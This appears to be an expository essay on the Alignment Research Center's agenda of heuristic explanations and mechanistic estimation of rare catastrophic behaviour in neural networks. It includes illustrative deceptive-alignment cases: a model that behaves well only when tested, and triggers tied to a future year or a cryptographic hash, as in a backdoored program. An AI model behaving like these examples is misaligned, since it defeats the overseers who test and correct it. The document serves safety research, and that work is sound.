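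A heuristic explanation assumes that there is no further pattern until someone points one out. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. If they find that one curve-detecting neuron feeds another, they accept the connection without first proving that no third neuron cancels the signal. ARC took the same approach with the network from the proof experiment. It approximated the error terms that the proofs had to bound, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were. The experiment covered one small network, and a person had worked out the explanation by hand.

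### Counting twin primes

These estimates rest on the *presumption of independence*, which has a long history in number theory. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, write the default guess for two events A and B as

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) · P(B)

Their main example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13.

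Suppose we want to estimate how many pairs of primes below one million differ by two. Near a number x, about one integer in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about one in seven near 1,000 and one in fourteen near 1,000,000. If whether x is prime were independent of whether x + 2 is prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up over every x below one million gives an estimate of 6,247 pairs.

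But x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even. Two unrelated numbers would both be odd a quarter of the time, whereas x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter. The chance that neither of two unrelated numbers is divisible by 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but neither x nor x + 2 is divisible by 3 only if x leaves a remainder of 2, which happens 1/3 of the time. Casselman, in *Why Do We Expect Lots of Twin Primes?*, derives a correction factor of 1 − 1/(q − 1)² for every odd prime q. Applying the corrections one at a time gives these figures.

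| Argument added | Multiply by | Estimated pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (independence) | | 6,247 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,248 |

The true count is 8,169, according to *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Assuming independence alone gave an estimate 24% too low, and the corrected estimate is 1% too high. The corrected formula is even more accurate for larger numbers. In The Prime Pages' *Twin Primes*, it misses by 56 pairs out of 440,312 below 10⁸ and by 1,262 out of 27,412,679 below 10¹⁰. Unlike extrapolations from a trend, these estimates didn't require anyone to count twin primes. Yet nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin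 primes, and until someone does, we can't rule out a connection that would change the estimate completely.

Such changes can be drastic. If we ask for pairs of primes that differ by one, assuming independence again gives an estimate of 6,247. Once we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, the estimate drops to one, the pair 2 and 3.

The table also shows that a valid argument can make an estimate worse. The argument about even numbers moved the estimate from 1,922 below the truth to 4,325 above it. Christiano and colleagues don't think any estimator could avoid this, and they add that someone who looks for valid but misleading arguments will usually find them. This matters for AI safety because an algorithm will search for the arguments, and the network it is trying to explain may have been under pressure to look harmless.

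### What a formal version needs

The twin-prime calculation relied on human judgement about which connections to consider. ARC needs something like a proof checker to automate this reasoning. A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "not shown". Christiano and colleagues proposed a *heuristic estimator*, which takes a quantity X and any set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a best guess, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). It has to accept several arguments at once because no single argument is conclusive, as with divisibility by 2 and by 3.

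They wanted the estimator to have six properties. The estimate of a constant should be that constant, and the estimate of a sum should be the sum of the estimates. Given a proof that X is at least zero, the estimate of X should also be at least zero. Adding irrelevant arguments should not change the estimate, and neither should repeating or reordering arguments. If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY should be the product of the estimates of X and Y.

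Christiano and colleagues call one simple estimator extremely unreasonable. It returns the midpoint between the best proven lower and upper bounds on a quantity. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. The best proven bounds on each product are 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each one 1/2, and its estimates add up to 2.

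More serious attempts also fail. Christiano and colleagues studied small circuits of logic gates and tried to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. In their three-input example, treating every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, because two of the gates share an input. A better estimator uses the arguments to decide which correlations to track, but its estimated probabilities are often below 0 or above 1. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the attempt to formalise this kind of reasoning, though by 2025 ARC had set aside the fully general language to concentrate on neural networks.

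### Outrageous coincidences

Even a perfect estimator would not help with behaviour that had no explanation. ARC bases its confidence that this doesn't happen on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect someone to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

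Whether a coincidence is "outrageous" depends on how many possibilities were searched to find it. Someone who examines a thousand possibilities, each with a 1% chance of occurring, should expect to find about ten that occur, and these need no explanation. ARC's claim is about coincidences that are much too unlikely for the search that found them to account for. Training is also a search, since gradient descent picks a network far more accurate than a random one.

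The Alignment Research Center turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every gate can run backwards. Each circuit takes in 3n bits and returns 3n bits. The coincidence, which ARC calls property P, is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. A circuit that flips every bit has property P for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

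The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* is that there is an efficient program V that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice and meets two conditions. V must accept every circuit with property P when given suitable advice, and it must reject 99% of random circuits whatever the advice. The advice serves as an explanation, which V checks.

ARC rejected simpler versions of the conjecture. In one, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, but then V could try a few random inputs and ignore the advice. Property P avoids this because V is unlikely to find a rare hit by sampling. If the conjecture said 100% of circuits instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most specialists think is false. One ARC researcher acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the 99% version is false too. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*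 proves that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. ARC says that a refutation might lead it to lose confidence that networks have explanations in its sense and to change direction.

The evidence for the general principle is mostly that it has held up for a long time. ARC's researchers looked at many famous theorems and conjectures and could nearly always find a simple reason to expect the result. The worst exception they found is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect such grids to exist for every size that is a multiple of four, but the researchers could not find a simple reason why they should. If the principle is right, it seems that either the conjecture is false or there is a simple reason that nobody has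 found.

### Surprise accounting

An algorithm that searches for explanations also needs a way to tell a good one from a bad one. The Alignment Research Center proposed adding up two kinds of surprise, both in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts how many things in the explanation just happened to work out, and the second counts what remains unexplained. A long, detailed explanation makes the behaviour less surprising but increases the first term.

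ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs feed two halves of seven gates each, and a final gate combines the halves. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
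| …and the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| …and so do the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing that an OR gate joins the circuit's two halves leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates makes the halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate, so the halves always give opposite outputs and the OR of the two is always TRUE.

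ARC knew it could stop there because it had built the circuit by choosing one half at random and making the other half a negated copy. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. By the same measure, a lookup table can explain what a network has memorised, provided no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

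The third row suggests that the search could be difficult. Just before the step that explained everything, fifteen more bits of explanation brought an improvement of less than a tenth of a bit, so a search guided only by the score would have almost no reason to continue. One critic of the agenda also pointed out that the method measures how good an explanation is once we know what to treat as independent, but doesn't tell us how to find that out. The critic asked which parts of an image network we should treat as independent when it produces the random texture of a cat's fur, and said that ARC had no guess. An ARC researcher replied that ARC had focused too much on its most specific ideas about explanations and had since become more flexible.

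### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that if ARC could explain how a network behaves in training, it would use the explanation to predict how the network will behave elsewhere, then use the predictions to define a better training objective. The plan depends on two of his claims, which he calls bets, that good explanations always exist and that finding them is not too hard.

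Christiano argues from experience that explanations exist. Someone might simulate billiard balls and find that they gather on one side of the table, or expect a search program to work 1% of the time and find that it works 99% of the time. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough for their analysis to agree with the experiment. He thinks neural networks differ from anything mathematicians have explained before only in being larger, though they look like an exception. If we give GPT-5.6 random problems from a simple distribution, it solves most of them, but we can only learn the rate by running the model and counting.

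His hope that explanations are not too hard to find comes from the history of mathematics, in which people have found and explained phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated phenomena, and ARC hopes that it can explain those too. This is the riskier bet, because the no-coincidence conjecture, even if true, guarantees only that short advice exists, and finding that advice may take an enormous search. In the surprise-accounting example, the person who built the circuit already knew the pattern, but nobody has that knowledge of a trained network.

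The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes looking for the explanation during training, making a small change to it with each change to the network. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that a formal definition of explanation would turn the task into a search problem with a score that is easy to compute. ARC was tentatively optimistic that obstacles to its plan would also be obstacles to mechanistic interpretability. If so, researchers who reject the plan as too hard may face the same difficulty in mechanistic interpretability.

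### Brute facts and what to explain first

David Matolcsi worked on this agenda at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, and left because he had become very sceptical of it. In 2025 he published his objections with ARC's support, warning that he had never fully understood how Christiano and Mark Xu saw the plan. Christiano replied in the comments in 2026.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. When GPT-2, an early language model, reads "Barack", it continues with "Obama". The reasons lie in American elections and ultimately in the whole history of the world, but the network has only learned that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack". Matolcsi calls this an *empirical regularity* and thinks an explanation should be allowed to take it for granted. But then the explanation might also take for granted that the model behaves nicely whenever it is tested,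 which would make it useless against a deceptive model.

Christiano conceded that this was a problem for ARC's view at the time. If even a logical fact, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, might be a brute fact, as ARC then thought, it was hard to say why honesty shouldn't be one too. ARC now wants to explain everything in a purely computational system, and accepts brute facts only where data come from the outside world. For instance, it should be possible to work out from a chess model's weights how much losing its queen lowers its chance of beating a particular opponent, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. This is one case of the matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that analysing a computation can always do at least as well as sampling it for the same effort.

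For those, Christiano proposed accepting the simplest facts that are enough to derive the model's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of the network. "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learner would treat it as a basic fact about the data. This is better than drawing a line by hand, but it depends on a measure of simplicity that he describes only very roughly. He admits that separating what a model has learned about the world from how it computes still needs real work.

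Another ARC researcher first hoped that a framework for explaining networks would be useful without solving this problem. He later agreed that Matolcsi was basically right, because any model realistic enough to be dangerous will have learned from real data. A possible way around this is to have one network generate the inputs and another determine what counts as a catastrophe, which makes the whole question mathematical. But researchers would then also have to explain the generating network, because it too learned from real data.

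Matolcsi's second objection is that an algorithm looking for the best explanation might use up its computation on irrelevant facts before it finds the deception. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. The algorithm might rediscover Newton's theory, which has nothing to do with why the model acts as it does. There could also be countless facts like this about the model's own thinking. ARC had considered working backwards from a *catastrophe detector*, such as a weaker, trusted model that is given a very long time to evaluate each action, but nobody knew how to trace the detector's output back to the parts of the strong model that mattered.

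One commenter replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem, since nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule. The answer was that training rewards good predictions, while an explanation has to expose scheming even where doing so doesn't improve the predictions. The answer seems stronger than the commenter's point, unless the scheming helps produce the good performance.

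Christiano replied by dropping the need for priorities in explaining computation. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, each with a different computational budget. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes for a single explanation of about the same size, learned during training, that would help answer typical questions about the network. A very specific question might need some extra advice. The explanation would leave out the many unimportant details, and an estimator would deal with them by spending more time on a question. Christiano acknowledges that this makes the agenda look more ambitious. He also accepts that ARC still has to choose which facts about the outside world to model, and would like these to be roughly the facts that the AI has learned.

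### Goals and tools

Some explanations refer to a goal. We expect to find food in a shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and stocking the shelves is their job, though we couldn't say which lorry will bring it. Matolcsi doubts that anyone could explain a world full of agents briefly in any other way. But "the AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is very capable" explains an honest picture and a faked one equally well. If the AI hires people or builds another AI to guard the vault, the same problem applies to explanations based on their goals.

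Christiano agreed about the other agents. If an AI builds a second AI, both the first AI and its overseers will be uncertain whether the second one is aligned. ARC would offer its methods to automated researchers as it does to human ones, but he said the agenda doesn't promise that all future systems will be aligned. He didn't say in his reply how much an explanation of the first AI may appeal to goals. Presumably an explanation of the whole computation can't stop at "it wants to", since the network computes the wanting too, but the approach would then have to achieve its full aim.

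Matolcsi's remaining objection is that an AI's success may depend on things outside the model, such as a Python interpreter, the web or people it talks to. Explaining that success would require explaining why these things work, but the contents of the internet aren't in the model's weights. ARC's position was that the explanation needs only as much information as the model has. Matolcsi couldn't see how such an explanation could account for what really happens, as opposed to what the model believes.

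Christiano chose to explain the model's real behaviour. The explanation would include learned facts about the environment, such as that a calculator returns accurate results, and ARC would train this part to predict the quantities that the explanation needs. He argued that if this part learned everything about the environment needed to predict the model's training performance, it would include at least everything the model could have learned. He conceded that this step of the plan has had less attention than the others, but he feels fairly good about it. He thinks that if ARC fails here, it will probably also have failed in well-defined settings such as a Python interpreter alone.

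### Where human concepts come back in, and the price in tractability

Neither a heuristic explanation nor the thing it explains has to involve human concepts. For example, "this network predicts its training data well" is a statement about numbers. But safety questions are about particular outcomes, which someone has to specify. ARC's catastrophe detector would leave this judgement to a weaker model that people trust, so only the weaker model would have to share our idea of a catastrophe. Matolcsi noted that ARC had only a vague idea of how to check that such a model stays trustworthy when it runs for a very long time and debates copies of itself. People would also design the formal language for the explanations, and their choices would affect which facts count as simple. If a dangerous behaviour were easy to state as a basic fact in that language, the explanation could leave it unexplained,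 and nobody could detect the omission by reading the explanation.

This approach gives up a lot of tractability. Mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time without producing a formal language for them, and ARC needs one that works for networks far larger than any object mathematicians have studied. Producing the explanations must also take only a small share of the compute used to train the model. And because ARC wants to build the explanations during training, its method would have to be used from the start. A company that kept adapting an old base model might have to train a new one from scratch, which Matolcsi thinks could be fatal to the plan.

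For now, ARC works on small networks with exactly defined tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list, where nothing has to be accepted without explanation. Matolcsi compared the programme to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another planning the road in New York. He said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several networks doing different tasks.

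## Predicting a network's behaviour from its weights

ARC now judges an explanation by how accurately an algorithm can use it to predict a network's behaviour. Jacob Hilton (2025) wrote in *Low probability estimation* that ARC had made progress with earlier standards, such as counting bits of surprise, but that it was unclear why an explanation had to meet them. The new standard is easier to justify, because an explanation that doesn't improve any prediction isn't much use. The prediction that matters most for safety is the probability that a network will do something catastrophic.

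### Catastrophes too rare to find by testing

Suppose a model has a one in ten billion chance of causing a catastrophe each time somebody uses it. If its developers test it a billion times, there is a 90% chance that they will see nothing wrong. If the public then uses it ten billion times a day, it will cause about one catastrophe a day.

The probability can also rise sharply when circumstances change. In Hilton's example of deceptive alignment, a model looks for clues to the current year in every document it reads. It behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032, then behaves completely differently. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that the rest of the news didn't fit. A cleaner example uses a *hash function* from cryptography, which scrambles its input in a way that is quick to compute and infeasible to reverse. If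 a model misbehaves only when its input hashes to a number that starts with fifty zeros, testers will not find such an input. But anyone who can read the rule in the model's weights knows that about one input in 2⁵⁰ will trigger it.

Developers therefore need to know less to estimate the probability of bad behaviour than to find the trigger. They only need a range of inputs that includes the trigger. If they don't know who will be president in 2032, they can fill in a random name, and do the same with other details. Hilton imagines a model with three neurons that each check for one clue, and that cause the bad behaviour when all three fire. If each neuron fires on one document in 10,000 and the clues are independent, all three will fire on one document in a trillion. An algorithm that found the three neurons could estimate that probability without an example of them firing together. Developers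 could then train the model to lower it.

### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) hope that such algorithms exist rests on the *matching sampling principle*. ARC researcher Michael Winer gives the average-case version in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which is that for any network architecture and any degree of precision, there is a *mechanistic estimator* that does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. The intuition is that someone who knows how a system works should be able to choose what to check at least as well as chance does.

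ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. If a model makes few errors on 100 random inputs, the estimator may not conclude that it makes few errors in general. The rule also applies to parts of the model, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs is not evidence that they are correlated elsewhere. A model that behaves well whenever someone tests it would fool any method that broke this rule.

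Winer illustrates it by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, which is about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 550 have an even number. An ordinary survey would estimate 55%, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator starts from the guess that each number is equally likely to go either way, and that one number's result says nothing about another's. The 1,000 results then count only for themselves, and the estimate becomes

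1/2 + 50/2³⁰ ≈ 50.000005%

The estimator may choose its 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it doesn't generalise from them. Mathematicians have proved that the two outcomes are about equally common. Nobody has proved that the outcomes for different numbers are independent, though Winer says this would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about primes. If they are not independent, the no-coincidence principle implies there is a reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice.

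This makes the matching sampling principle hard to refute. If a mechanistic estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can say that the estimator lacked the right advice or that nobody has found the right algorithm. Hilton said in 2025 that ARC's researchers could classify most individual cases confidently, but an outsider can't apply a definition that exists only as their shared judgement.

### Cumulant propagation, worked by hand

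ARC's best example so far is *cumulant propagation*, an algorithm for the multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest neural networks. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the inputs are random, so is every value inside the network. The algorithm summarizes the distribution of these values with a few numbers and calculates how each layer changes those numbers.

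The summary numbers are called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so they measure how far a distribution departs from that shape. Multiplying by weights changes cumulants according to an exact rule. ReLU is harder, so the algorithm approximates its effect with a series expansion.

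A tiny network shows the method. It has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each Gaussian with average 0 and variance 1, followed by two hidden ReLU units and an output that also passes through ReLU:

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

We want the average value of y. The weights give z₁ and z₂ an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a covariance of −0.6. Passing a Gaussian of this kind through ReLU gives an average of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. For the covariance c = −0.6, the series is

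Cov(h₁, h₂) = c/4 + c²/(4π) + c⁴/(48π) + … ≈ −0.150 + 0.029 + 0.001 ≈ −0.120

The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has a mean of 0, a variance of 0.341 + 0.341 + 2 × 0.120 ≈ 0.922, and a standard deviation of 0.960. We then approximate h₁ − h₂ as Gaussian and apply the ReLU formula again, which gives 0.960 × 0.399 ≈ 0.383.

This network is small enough to solve exactly, and the true average is √3.2/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.357. The estimate is about 7% too high because h₁ − h₂ isn't Gaussian. For instance, both units are off 15% of the time, which makes the difference exactly zero.

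The variance of y is 0.334, so averaging the network's output over N random inputs gives a typical error of √(0.334/N). That equals our error of 0.026 when N is about 480. Including the fourth-order cumulant of h₁ − h₂ (the third is zero by symmetry) improves the estimate to 0.377, which is as accurate as averaging about 800 samples.

Two units are a hard case for this method. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of terms, which makes the sum much closer to Gaussian. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, show that the mean squared error shrinks as 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of units in each layer and K is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. The series works well for covariances between different units, which are small in a wide network. But they had to compute each unit's own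 variance separately, as we did above, because cutting the series short there leaves an error that extra width doesn't remove.

### From small language models to random networks

ARC first tried to estimate rare events in language models. For *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Hilton and Gabriel Wu took transformers (the architecture behind today's chatbots) with one, two or four layers, and trained no new behaviour into them. They chose a token at random, such as "tree", and defined the "catastrophe" as the model giving that token the highest probability of coming next. The inputs came from eight simple distributions, with every token chosen independently, and the catastrophe's probability ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The researchers measured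 the true probabilities with a billion runs.

Their best method that used the model's internals ran the model on sample inputs and split each final internal state into two parts. It then treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, so n samples gave n² artificial states. The competing methods used *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from a distribution where the event is more common and then corrects for the change.

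Importance sampling did best. In two of the models, the better of the two importance-sampling methods had an average loss of 2.2 and 3.2 (lower is better), compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the recombination method and 6.5 and 6.9 for guessing a constant probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later found that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the event, so its estimate falls to zero. It also found that the recombination method tends to overestimate, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. The 2024 comparison was therefore less decisive than the scores suggest, though it gave no sign that looking inside a model was the better approach.

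ARC then went back to much simpler networks, where proofs were possible. In 2025 it studied a single layer of ReLU units and estimated the probability that all of them are on at once. Its mechanistic method improved faster than sampling as the amount of computation grew. That probability is the expectation of a random product, in which each unit contributes a 1 if it is on and a 0 if it is off. In 2026, ARC reported fairly general mechanistic methods, competitive with sampling, for problems of this form.

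Wu and colleagues extended the work to deeper networks. Their algorithms use the weights of a particular untrained network, which are random, to estimate its average output without running it. For a fixed number of layers, they proved that their best algorithm reaches a given small error with about n times less computation than sampling, though the proof assumes activation functions simpler than ReLU. They also tested ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, using 17 billion samples to find the true answers. For the same amount of computation, the algorithm's error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

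The rare-event results matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether the value exceeded 3, and estimated how often it did. With enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling gives almost no information about events rarer than one in 5,695. With the same computation, the algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events about 100 times rarer than that. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to imitate a larger random one by reducing an estimated error instead of a sampled one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

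Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares this progress to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, and the inductive step is to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights, which he expects to be much harder. ARC also studies tiny trained networks and says that good estimates are hard to produce even for these.

### An open contest

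In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on ARC's algorithms. Entrants had to estimate the average output of every unit in the last layer of a random ReLU network within a fixed budget of computation, using any method, including sampling. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper, but says the organisers strongly expect the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

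The warm-up round used networks with eight layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), Phase 1 used 32 layers of the same width and offered $50,000 in prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the leading methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers responded by making the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, so that cumulant methods would be more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation depends on the number of layers divided by the width. This ratio was 1/32 in the warm-up round, 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2. Phase 2 offers a further $100,000 in prizes and accepts entries until 17 October 2026. When it opened, the organisers were still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on fresh networks.

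*A technique census of Phase 1* is an unofficial survey of the methods that entrants had described in public, compiled by one participant with help from a language model. It attributes the failure of cumulant methods to small errors in the averages, which each layer passes on to the next. Tracking only the first two orders of cumulants gave an error about 40 times that of plain sampling. The improvement from adding third-order cumulants fell from a factor of 46 with four layers to 1.3 with 32, and the fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes.

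Several of the better methods combined sampling with knowledge of the network. Doubling the input of one of these networks doubles its output, so an entrant can handle the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Two teams independently chose the same 66,048 evenly spread directions. Another team used cumulants to predict the averages in the sixth layer, measured how far its samples were from those predictions, and corrected the final answer accordingly. This reduced the variance by a factor of 2.4 on networks the team hadn't used to develop the method. The entrants at the top of the leaderboard published nothing, so their methods may be different.

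None of this refutes the matching sampling principle, which claims only that a good mechanistic estimator exists. But it does show that finding one is difficult, even for networks with no learned structure and even when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers money and clever people with powerful AI assistants spend weeks on it. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* allow for this difficulty by reserving some of the money for the method that most improves understanding, and say that ARC is less interested in heavy sampling and finely tuned constants.

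### ARC's pipeline for a trained model

Winer describes how estimates could eventually make a powerful AI safe. He speaks for himself and not for the whole of ARC.

1. Watch the network during training and detect each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice that makes a mechanistic estimator more accurate.
3. Use the estimator, along with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate the probability of catastrophe.
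4. Train the model to reduce this estimate until it is acceptably small.

ARC might add mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that seem good for the wrong reasons, but Winer treats it as optional.

The fourth step would let gradient descent reduce the probability of a dangerous event that never occurs in the training samples, because an estimate could include the event anyway. Ordinary gradient descent improves a network only on the samples, so it does nothing to prevent such an event. Hilton expects models trained on estimates to generalise very differently, even if the training is no more efficient overall. The 30% error that Wu and colleagues achieved would be good enough for this, since a developer mainly needs to know whether the risk is one in a million or one in a trillion.

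When a model is trained against an estimate, it also receives no penalty for dangerous behaviour that the estimator overlooks. Training might even favour that behaviour if it improves performance. Winer therefore says the estimator must be adversarially robust, which is a much stronger requirement than being accurate on average.

### Why ARC would watch the training

Analysing a finished model's weights would be more convenient, but ARC thinks this can't work in the worst case, for a reason that comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that it still works but its code is no longer informative. Winer describes the result as code that reveals nothing except the program's input-output behaviour. The standard definition is slightly weaker, and requires only that if two programs of the same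 length behave identically, nobody can feasibly tell which of them the scrambled code came from. Under either description, studying a network's weights would be hopeless if they were scrambled this way.

A simpler program illustrates the problem. Let G be a function that turns any 128-bit number into a 256-bit number that looks random. The program stores one 256-bit number y, and misbehaves if a user enters a number s for which G(s) = y. If the programmer chose y at random, there is almost certainly no such s, and the program is safe. If she chose s first and stored G(s) as y, entering s will make the program misbehave. Cryptographers believe that for some functions G, nobody can tell these two programs apart in any feasible time, even with the full code, although someone who had watched the programmer choose y would know immediately.

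Whenever the model learns a fact, ARC wants the estimator to receive the same fact as advice. If the model later used chemistry that no human knows to do harm, the estimator would already have that chemistry as advice. Winer accepts, as a very loose description, that this means training a second model that is honest by construction.

Nobody has shown that gradient descent produces weights as opaque as these programs, and many interpretability researchers work on finished models in the hope that it doesn't. The argument matters to ARC, which wants methods that don't depend on that hope. Watching the programmer helps because anyone can recognise the step of choosing s, but gradient descent makes an enormous number of tiny changes, and a piece of structure might be no easier to recognise while it is forming than after it has formed.

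### What is missing

The largest gap is between random and trained weights. Cumulant propagation works on random networks because nothing has arranged their parts, so it can safely treat them as unrelated. Training arranges the parts, so this assumption is no longer safe. Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, which training selected, and a random part that their existing methods could handle, but they leave this for future work.

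For the structured part, Winer's best guess is that the advice should consist of compressed descriptions. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing network, which learned entirely by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed would in principle reproduce the whole network, but it would be useless as advice because running it means repeating the training. Longer programs might run faster, and perhaps the advice should be a sequence of increasingly long and fast programs. Winer calls these ideas half-baked. ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and he says it would be "a huge red flag" if that continued.

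The second gap is handling real data. Wu and colleagues know the exact distribution of their inputs, but nobody can write down a formula for what people ask a chatbot. Learning how many users want help with homework requires counting them, which seems to break the rule against generalising from samples. Winer replies that gradient descent has optimised the model to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimised the world in this way. ARC can therefore learn about the inputs by sampling, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. He mentions one exception, that somebody might deliberately poison the data.

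In simple cases, this approach is more accurate than running the model on the same data. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance of 1 and an unknown average that happens to be 0, and we want the average output of one ReLU unit. Running T examples through the unit and averaging the outputs gives an error variance of 0.34/T. Using the same examples to estimate the average input, and then calculating the average output from that estimate, gives 0.25/T. This requires knowing in advance that the inputs are Gaussian. For real text, researchers would need a suitable family of distributions to choose from, and Winer says that ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of the problem.

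Matolcsi's objection about things outside the model applies here too. An audience member told Hilton that dangerous situations would probably be long and interactive. Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover a model that acts over many steps and runs its own code, and said this sounded "scarily ambitious".

Finally, the pipeline needs something to align the model to. Winer asks for a mathematically well-defined function, even a very slow one, that takes a model's outputs or the state of the world and scores how good they are. He doesn't think anyone can write down such a function for morality. He prefers something close to ARC's earlier plan, in which the AI leaves hard questions to the user's future self. The function would still have to distinguish a world that the user will rightly judge good from one where the AI has influenced her judgement. Winer calls this the most neglected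 part of ARC's agenda. He thinks if ARC's tools work at all, they could be used to train a model towards such a target, but he doesn't expect anyone to be able to test this for years.

### Where human concepts come back in, and the price in tractability

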